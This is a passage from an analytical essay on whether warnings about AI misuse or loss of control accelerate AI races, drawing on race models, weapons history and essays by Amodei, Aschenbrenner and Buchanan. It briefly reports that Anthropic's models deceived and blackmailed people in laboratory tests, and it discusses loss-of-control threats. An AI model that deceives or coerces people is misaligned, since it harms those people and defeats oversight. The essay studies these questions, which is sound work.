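Tan also considers a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of keeping control at 50%, the rival's at 40% and the loss from the disaster at 10, then letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 1. That equals the cost of building, so the state will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified moving fast by claiming to be a safer developer than the alternatives.

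The saviour premium grows with the size of the disaster. A loss-of-control warning could therefore give a government that was not racing a reason to start, if it fully believed the warning and thought its own engineers were more careful than its rival's. A speaker can guard against this by arguing that nobody yet knows how to keep control, since the premium disappears when a state thinks itself no safer than its rival. No similar argument works for a misuse warning, because it does not matter there which state is more careful.

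Tan supports this by noting that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning about extinction. This is weak evidence, because better AI models would have increased both the warnings and the investment.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar among companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When few firms are racing, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

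A firm in that position already accepts the loss-of-control warning, so more persuasion would not help it, but a credible promise would. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can gain. The leader in the Subversion situation gets no such benefit, perhaps because the states in Roussel's model can only race or stop, while these firms can adjust their spending gradually. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may publicly call for regulation because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to cut corners.

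### Knowing how close the rival is

A warning about a rival state may include an estimate of the rival's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest papers to model an AI race, found that such information can itself be dangerous.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own and about 42% if both know everything. Ignorance is safest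 here because a team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when teams dislike each other less, openness can be safer than having each team know only its own capability.

Their model has no counterpart to C. A disaster is worth 0 and a rival's success is never worth less, so the most hostile team regards the two as equally bad. The model therefore has no parameter that could change in response to a warning that losing control would be far worse than losing the race. It can show the effect of a warning about a rival state, since lower enmity always reduces the risk.

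The result about information also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead is certain to win. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager varied this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, and that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close, as when an official warns that a rival is only months behind, have more reason to cut corners on safety.

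In another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Warnings that portray each side to the other as an implacable enemy could remove that restraint.

### The step from warning to belief

In all these models, the modeller chooses the values of W and C, and none of the models shows how a warning changes a listener's estimate of either. The claim that misuse warnings raise W and loss-of-control warnings raise C is therefore an inference from the content of the warnings. Karnofsky's friend, who heard about the danger but remembered the power, would have raised W instead of C.

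Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact that is the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They do argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since November 2023. But a government can set up a safety institute because it fears terrorists. The stability of a pause also depends on how C compares with W, and neither the polls nor the institutes measure that. Nobody knows whether a real president would put C closer to 1 or to 22.

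A loss-of-control warning could fail to prevent a race if it convinces only one state. In the worked example, suppose W is 1 for both states, and the warning raises C to 3 for one state but leaves it at 1 for the other. The unconvinced state races whatever the other does, and the convinced state's best reply is to race as well, so the warning changes neither state's choice. Even if both states were convinced, each would still need some reason to think that the other was.

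The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians compete for power on a four-year cycle, which can reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. If a president expects any loss of control to come after he leaves office, but a headline about China's lead to come before the next election, his C is smaller and his W is larger than the country's.

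## How states and terrorists reacted to warnings about earlier weapons

The history of earlier weapons can sometimes show whether a warning changed what a government believed, which race models cannot. Letters, memoirs and a stolen computer record what a few people did after hearing about a new weapon, and occasionally why. The usual evidence that warning people about an enemy's weapon makes them want one comes from three episodes: Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, a Japanese army doctor's reading of a 1925 treaty, and a message that Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999.

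### Einstein's letter and the American bomb

On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He closed by hinting that Germany might build one first. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for watchfulness, research money and a supply of ore, but he did not ask Roosevelt to build a bomb.

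Roosevelt heard the message in October from Alexander Sachs, a banker who knew him, and saw its aim as defensive, to stop the Nazis from blowing America up. He appointed a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. Very little happened for most of the next two years.

A warning from Britain mattered more. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. That was far too low, but it made a bomb look small enough for an aircraft to carry. They told British officials that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Their warning about the danger thus also told Britain what it could gain from having a bomb. Britain's MAUD Committee, which followed up their work, concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was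 feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. It added that no nation would want to be caught without one, even if the war ended first. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, brought these findings to Roosevelt that October, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. The army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project.

Fear of a German bomb was certainly one reason the United States built its own, and the documentary evidence for this is about as strong as such evidence gets. The case that Einstein's letter in particular led to the American bomb is much weaker, because by late 1941 Roosevelt also had an ally's estimate that a bomb would work and a war that his country was about to enter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's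 efforts to warn policymakers and keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best.

The programme also continued after the warning no longer applied. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because he feared a German bomb, left the programme. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the weapon on Japan, which had not been part of the warnings.

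Stopping publication did not work well either. Szilard had campaigned harder than any other physicist to keep fission research out of the journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb. His letter probably changed little, because Soviet spies had already sent home the British findings.

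### Shiro Ishii and the treaty against germ warfare

In June 1925 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to ban the use of poison gas and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteria in war. After the First World War everybody knew what gas could do, but hardly anyone had tried germ warfare. Anyone who read the treaty, known as the Geneva Protocol, could infer that diplomats thought bacteria potent enough to outlaw.

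Shiro Ishii, a young Japanese army doctor, seems to have taken the ban on biological weapons as a sign that they might be hugely powerful. According to a lecture by Tsuchiya on Japan's wartime medical atrocities, this reasoning led him to lobby his superiors for research. *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, from the educational group Pacific Atrocities Education, gives the same account and adds his argument that bacteria would cost less than conventional arms. After a long tour of foreign laboratories, Ishii got a post at the army's medical college in 1930 and a research laboratory in Tokyo in 1932. From 1936 he ran Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where his staff killed prisoners in experiments. The army used his germs against Soviet troops in 1939 and later against Chinese cities.

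The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty belonged to the laws of war and did not itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling them. It also provided no means of verification, according to Grunden and Tuovinen (2025) in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Japan did not ratify it until long after the Second World War. The warning that came with the ban gave an ambitious officer a reason to want the weapons, and the treaty did not prohibit him from making them.

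This is weaker evidence of cause than the American case, because it rests on other people's accounts of what Ishii thought in 1925. His laboratory opened seven years later, after the army had seized Manchuria and had new uses for such a weapon. Ishii also wanted to raise the standing of the army's medical officers, which a weapons programme of their own would do. *Chemical and biological weapons*, an editorial in a scientific journal, attributes the spread of such research among developed countries in the 1920s to the appeal of deterrence. A Japanese programme might well have started without the treaty, though perhaps later or under someone less driven.

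The Geneva Protocol's warning tempted Ishii to pursue biological weapons, but dozens of other governments signed the Protocol and did nothing on his scale. Zanders argues that by making these methods illegitimate, it laid the foundation for the later treaties that banned the weapons altogether.

In 1942 Japanese troops in eastern China advanced into areas that their own side had contaminated with biological weapons. A captured Japanese soldier later told American interrogators that there had been more than 10,000 casualties and about 1,700 deaths. Japan's biological weapons programme continued anyway, which suggests that a weapon's danger to its makers does little to deter them if they think better planning would prevent such accidents.

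### What al-Zawahiri wrote

The evidence about al-Qaeda is a message that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, about a book on chemical and biological weapons. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", he wrote, by repeatedly saying how easily people could make such weapons from available materials. He went on to list their merits: they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, doctors would notice an attack only days later, and defence was very difficult. The message was on one of two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, and that the seller said had come from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy.

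Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri had heard the warning of the American defense secretary, William Cohen, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that as much anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. Cohen grossly exaggerated, since the toll would depend on the quality of the spores, the weather and the method of release. In Afghanistan, American forces allegedly found a photograph of Cohen with the bag, but al-Zawahiri did not name him.

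A month after the message, al-Zawahiri and Atif started a weapons programme code-named Yogurt, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They hired a Pakistani microbiologist, who bought equipment and collected papers but failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, was still setting up a laboratory near Kandahar when the invasion ended the work.

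Bostrom's account of attention hazards fits this sequence well. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so al-Qaeda was already looking for them. By al-Zawahiri's account, the warnings drew the group's attention to biological weapons. They also made these weapons seem easier to produce than they were. An adversary who believes that making anthrax takes only a few thousand dollars and a library is more likely to try it, but also more likely to fail.

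There are reasons to discount his testimony. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which would mean that a demonstration prompted it. A second article from the Combating Terrorism Center dates the increase in chemical and biological work to the group's move to Afghanistan in 1996. In March 1999, nearly six weeks before the message, Sharaf-al-Din (1999), in *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, reported that defendants in an Egyptian military trial had confessed that bin Laden's followers already had such weapons. Such confessions are poor evidence, and nothing investigators found in Afghanistan supports this one, but the report shows that the subject was being discussed before al-Zawahiri read the book.

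Other explanations concern the group's aims. Harmouch (2026) attributes the weapons work to a longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear effort and notes that bin Laden spoke of wanting a deterrent. The former intelligence officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, argues that the leaders chose weapons to suit their intended targets, however hard those weapons were to get. These accounts explain why al-Qaeda wanted a weapon of mass destruction, and they are consistent with al-Zawahiri's narrower claim that American alarm pointed him to this one. There is little reason to think that he made up that claim for a private message to a colleague.

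The SIPRI researchers who studied chemical and biological warfare around 1970 considered whether publishing might spread dangerous knowledge, and decided that secrecy mostly kept the public ignorant: "Governments find things out for themselves." That is a good argument about a state with its own laboratories, but a bad one about a small group in Afghanistan with two computers and no microbiologist. If both points are right, public alarm adds least to the knowledge of the strongest adversaries and most to that of the weakest, although the weakest are also the least able to act on it.

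### When the danger included the maker

The closest match in weapons history to a loss-of-control warning came from inside the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled in his 1956 memoir that he had thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity. In the race models' terms, he judged the harm from disaster, C, to be far greater than any loss from a rival's victory.

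The project continued. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and he later insisted that there had never been a real danger. Compton's willingness to lose the war rather than take the risk was therefore never tested. But the episode shows that people in a desperate race took a warning of universal harm seriously enough to check it, which they could do because they agreed on the relevant physics. AI experts have no comparable calculation, and in Karnofsky's informal survey they disagreed widely about the danger.

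Nuclear winter was a public warning of the same sort. In December 1983, five scientists led by Richard Turco, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated in *Science* that smoke from cities burned in a large nuclear war could block most sunlight for weeks and bring land temperatures down to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a country that launched a massive first strike might destroy itself through the climate even if its victim never fired back. Later models predicted less cooling, and some scientists began to call it a nuclear autumn, but the estimated effects on harvests remained alarming.

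The American and Soviet governments both heard the warnings about nuclear winter. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor. A month later his defense department sent Congress a report that accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that it strengthened the case for the administration's existing policies, including missile defence. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until about 1986. The two countries then signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and another on long-range weapons in 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act.

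Gorbachev's own account is better evidence than we have for most warnings, but he gave it long afterwards and it makes him look good. He was also dealing with a failing economy, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and an American president who disliked nuclear weapons, so the warning may have helped him justify cuts he wanted for other reasons. The Pentagon's report, by contrast, shows how easily officials can agree with a warning of universal harm and carry on as before.

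Several states sought the bomb after 1983. Pakistan kept enriching uranium through the 1980s and tested weapons in 1998, as did India. Iraq launched a crash programme in 1990, and North Korea carried out its first test in 2006. South Africa was still adding to its small arsenal when the warning came out, and dismantled it around 1990 for reasons related to the end of the Cold War and of white rule.

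These states could believe the climate models and still want a bomb. Nuclear winter would come from using weapons on many cities, while a government that wants a bomb mostly wants to own a few so that nobody attacks it. The warning did not reduce that benefit and may have increased it, since a threat that endangers everyone is frightening. Uncontrolled superintelligence differs because the harm would come from building and running the system, and its builder could not safely store it the way states store warheads. People who compare the two dangers, as the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI did, are right about the scale, but the comparison will probably also give superintelligence some of the appeal of a nuclear deterrent.

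### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists argued that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the viruses that normally limit bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants in every country, starting with the one where it escaped. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and they asked laboratories not to try and funders not to pay for it.

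Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had been planning to make them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the subject, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. No government is known to have responded by trying to make a mirror bacterium, but this is limited evidence that none has, since outsiders would not see a secret weapons programme.

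The mirror-bacteria warning is the best available evidence that warnings of universal harm produce restraint. The warning came first and Adamala changed course for the stated reason, so the causal link is fairly strong for individual scientists. It is weaker evidence about states, because restraint meant giving up almost nothing. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, no rival was about to finish one, and chemists could still make the field's useful products, mirror-image molecules that the body breaks down slowly and that might make good drugs. AI systems are useful and profitable at every level below the dangerous one, so a developer asked to stop is giving up much more than Adamala did.

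The warning also depends on its audience wanting to survive. Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult with money and scientists, tried to spread anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, though it had only a harmless vaccine strain. A warning that a weapon would harm everyone could attract a group like that, so there are exceptions to the argument that nobody wants a weapon that nobody can control.

### A warning that ended a weapons programme

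In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. SIPRI records that a "rising tide of concern" about chemical and biological weapons had led to hearings in Congress and a presidential policy review. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that germs were a cheap way to kill on a mass scale, so a rich country with nuclear weapons had every reason not to develop them first and set an example for poorer enemies. This was a misuse warning, because it concerned deliberate use by enemies, and it used an attention hazard as an argument for disarmament.

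It was easy for Nixon to listen, because his generals doubted that biological weapons had much military use and he kept his nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union, like Japan in Ishii's time, built the weapons after signing a ban on them. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme behind a civilian front, Biopreparat, partly because its officials did not believe that the Americans had really stopped.

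### How far these episodes can support a conclusion about AI

The Einstein letter and the al-Zawahiri message are well known because a weapons programme followed each of them. Nobody has collected the warnings that officials read, filed and forgot, and there must be far more of those. Any estimate of how often warnings lead to acquisition will therefore be much too high if it is based on the famous cases. These cases can show only that warnings sometimes lead to acquisition and, in al-Zawahiri's case, that the mechanism Bostrom described is real.

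The cases on the other side are selected too. Fusion in the atmosphere, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria come to mind because they resemble loss of control, but they also differ from it. Physicists quickly ruled out fusion in the atmosphere, nuclear winter is a danger of using nuclear weapons, so owning them stays attractive, and nobody had a commercial reason to want mirror bacteria. The most important difference is that no earlier weapon had aims of its own. Hatz notes that historians have no counterfactual to compare with and often only a single instance. She reports that scholars also find big differences between AI and the fields it is compared with, such as the dominant role of private companies in AI and the speed of its progress.

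In each of the three cases of acquisition, the people who heard the warning were already fighting, preparing to fight, or interested in getting a weapon of mass destruction. None shows a warning leading a contented government to join an arms race. The frightening letter to Roosevelt led to only $6,000 in funding, and larger sums came after somebody credible told him that the bomb would work. Governments in 2026 can see that AI systems work without an equivalent of the MAUD report, so a new warning that an enemy may misuse AI probably influences them less than Frisch and Peierls influenced British officials in 1940.

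## Terrorists or hostile states as the threat in misuse warnings

Some misuse warnings about AI describe a terrorist or a lone killer, and others describe a hostile government, usually China's. Which threat a writer describes largely determines what the writer asks for. In the same way, Frisch and Peierls recommended a British atomic bomb because they feared a state with cities that Britain could threaten in return. That advice would have been useless against a terrorist such as al-Zawahiri.

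### One essay with two villains

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses terrorists and hostile states in separate chapters of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. In both chapters he imagines the same AI system, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. Because the author and the technology are the same, any difference between the remedies he proposes probably comes from whether the threat is terrorists or a hostile state.

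In the chapter on terrorists, Amodei argues that people who want to kill at random have mostly lacked the skill to release a plague, which has mostly belonged to trained biologists with a lot to lose. AI could give that skill to a "disturbed loner". Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

His remedies withhold help from the attacker or limit the damage. He wants AI companies to train models to refuse, and to run a separate filter to catch what the training misses. On some Anthropic models the filter accounts for almost 5% of running costs, so he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders, since in an MIT study 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu. He also wants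 transparency laws for AI developers, followed by narrower rules on bioweapons, as well as better vaccines and early detection.

None of these measures requires a lead over another country. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks it might work here because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." China is therefore a possible partner when the threat is terrorism.

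The next chapter is about people who might use AI to seize power, and Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list. He argues that a threatened country could defend itself with its own drones and cyberdefences only if its AI were about as powerful as the attacker's, so its safety would depend on the balance of power in AI. He also fears that each generation of AI will help to build the next, so that whoever leads may become impossible to catch. He makes no argument about the balance of power in the chapter on terrorists, because owning a powerful model does not protect a city from a virus that somebody has already released.

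He therefore wants democracies to stop selling China chips, chip-making tools and data centres, which he calls perhaps the most important single step. He also wants AI companies to supply the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, because in the end democracies have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He adds firm limits, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and an international taboo on the worst abuses. These would restrict how democracies use powerful AI, but he still thinks they must have it.

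Amodei's concern about hostile states also affects what he is willing to ask for on loss of control. He thinks loss of control is a real danger, and reports that Anthropic's own models have deceived and blackmailed people in laboratory tests. But he calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. That argument would be much weaker if terrorists were the only misuse threat in his essay, since they do not train the most advanced models.

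### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei's solution is to keep chips from autocracies for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar proposal earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published in June 2024 after leaving the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligence.

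In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

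Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, and he treats it as another reason to lead. He argues that a two-month lead would leave the United States no time for safety, while a two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to safety research. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state that cheated could gain everything. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

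Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), is mostly about the good that AI could do, and a passage reproduced in EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024) calls for a "positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off". But the essay too proposes that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead, partly by keeping chips from its rivals, and then share the benefits with countries that support it, which Amodei calls the "entente" strategy. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

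Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, makes the most recent case for a US lead over China. He and Tantum Collins, another former White House official, wrote *The Bitter Struggle*, due in November 2026. In the GZERO Media podcast *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build this lead and then use it to put safety first. He also wants the country to use AI for national security and to keep it from concentrating too much power in companies or the state. Penguin Random House's description of the book (2026) presents this conflict over power inside democracies as a deeper challenge than the contest with autocracy.

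All three men name a hostile state and want to reach powerful AI before it does, but they want the lead partly to allow for caution. Whether a lead would allow for caution depends on two further assumptions.

The first is that extra time would be enough to make the system controllable. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the companion website to a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects this, arguing that engineers understand AI so poorly that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence. If that is right, the main effect of a two-year lead is that the leading country loses control first. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late-2025 ChinaTalk interview, the hosts summarise Buchanan as believing that a lead in computing power provides "time, not safety".

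Buchanan also says in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology. This loss-of-control warning about one country could give an American official the motive to hurry that Tan calls the "saviour premium".

The second assumption is that a government which accepts the need for a lead will later agree to use it to proceed more cautiously. The public record in September 2026 was discouraging. In the NPR interview *With AI, what's more important for the U.S* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), the White House correspondent Emily Feng said that President Trump's stated reason for pressing on was that China would otherwise build the technology first, however dangerous it was. He had also reversed limits on selling advanced chips to China. He had therefore accepted that China was a threat and that the US must hurry, but had adopted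 neither the caution nor the chip ban that Amodei considers most important. Feng mentioned other influences on Trump, including advice from technology executives and about $1 trillion of data centre investment that was supporting the economy, so China may be the reason he finds easiest to give.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, the clearest policy proposal that follows the hostile-state reading. The Commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and asked for the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The proposal dealt only with acquisition and included none of the safety spending that Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted a lead to make possible.

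The Commission barely explained why in its report, but one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave Reuters two reasons. The first was that the countries quickest to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power, which is almost purely the prize reading. The second was that China was already racing towards AGI, which not everyone accepts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and his co-authors, concludes that even in 2026 China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Neither reason bears on whether the United States could control what it built. Helberg was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military.

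The recommendation came five months after *Situational Awareness*, which also foresaw a government AGI project. The timing does not show that Aschenbrenner persuaded the commissioners. Congress had set up the Commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, so its members did not need an essay to see China as the threat, and the Manhattan Project is the first comparison most Americans would think of for such a project.

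We cannot tell from the texts what readers took from them, or what those readers would have done without them. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Jeremy Kahn (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, recommended Amodei's 2026 essay more for its remedies than its warnings. An official in a hurry might pay more attention to the warnings.

### Whether naming China makes the race worse

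The best-known case against the hostile-state warning is Grace Werner's, published in Palladium in August 2024. She argues that AI companies describe AI as a contest between "us" and China because almost nothing else wins support from both American parties. Political scientists call this securitisation. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to a country's existence, and if the audience accepts that, measures that were once hard to justify become legitimate.

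There is good evidence that companies have used the message. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the newly inaugurated Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The message's effect is harder to show. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but ChatGPT came out between those dates and would have given any defence ministry a reason to spend more.

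The drawback, Werner argues, is that Chinese leaders hear the message too. If they believe that whoever falls behind will be permanently subjugated, they have reason to catch up by any means, including theft. If they think they cannot catch up, they have reason to stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Each side then takes the other's actions as confirmation of its fears.

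Her evidence for the Chinese half of this loop is weaker. She points to Beijing's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chip-making, and to a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. But she presents the restrictions as retaliation for American trade measures, so they are weak evidence of how companies' statements affected Beijing. The fund was China's third in a decade, so the policy predates the messaging she criticises.

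People who favour the warning reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone says. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing an AI race date from then. Aschenbrenner expects soaring AI revenues and huge data centres to alert Beijing even if American essayists say nothing. Werner partly agrees. She thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival get ahead, and she accepts that whether China catches up depends far more on talent and hardware than on rhetoric. She also grants that alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed while Washington lagged.

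The reply is convincing about AI in general but less so about superintelligence, because a country can want to sell AI and use it in its factories and army without trying to build a system that might conquer the world or escape. Feng makes a similar distinction. She says Chinese planning documents show a wish to develop AI and apply it quickly, but it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could destroy humanity. If Beijing has not yet decided to race for superintelligence, repeated American claims that a few months' lead will be decisive could still influence its decision.

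Naming China has another drawback that the reply does not address, which is that the speaker may later need Chinese cooperation. When Amodei called in September 2026 for laboratories to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily described this as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem. A warning about terrorists does not accuse any government whose help might be needed.

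### When a warning about terrorists becomes one about states

Some misuse warnings combine terrorists and hostile states. Aschenbrenner fears that terrorists and North Korea could steal the weights of a superintelligent AI model, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use it to make new biological weapons. His immediate remedy is to guard the AI laboratories. But he also argues that only American leadership could produce a system for stopping the spread of such weapons, as he believes it did for nuclear weapons. He therefore treats the terrorist threat as another reason for the United States to win the AI race.

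Arguments for export controls can also cite both terrorists and hostile states. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips and model weights, justifying it partly by rival militaries' use of AI and partly by the danger that AI would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. (The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.) Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy under Biden and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, relied on the threat from a hostile state when asked to justify the controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He argued that China's army and intelligence services would use whatever its technology companies had.

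One way to tell whether a measure is aimed at terrorists or at a hostile state is to ask which of them it would stop. Keeping chips out of China does nothing about a terrorist who subscribes to an American chatbot, so a chip ban is a measure against a state even when an official also mentions terrorism. A filter on the chatbot would stop or at least slow the terrorist, but not a government that trains its own models. Protecting model weights from theft works against both. A warning about terrorists can therefore lend support to a policy of getting ahead of China, and an observer who looked only at the official justification would attribute the policy to the wrong warning.

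Research on AI and war has also shifted towards hostile states. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds that since *Situational Awareness* appeared, this research has dealt almost entirely with conflict between great powers, and much less with terrorists and other non-state groups. Studies of war would probably focus mostly on states anyway, but an official who consults them for advice on AI misuse will find far more about beating a rival than about the screening and safeguards that might stop a terrorist.

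## Mutual assured AI malfunction, a deterrence proposal that uses both warnings

The plans of Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Buchanan all require China to tolerate an American lead long enough for the United States to use it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, thought no great power would. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that a state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence would sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter anyone from trying to build it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering ruin in return.

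### Why either outcome would alarm a rival

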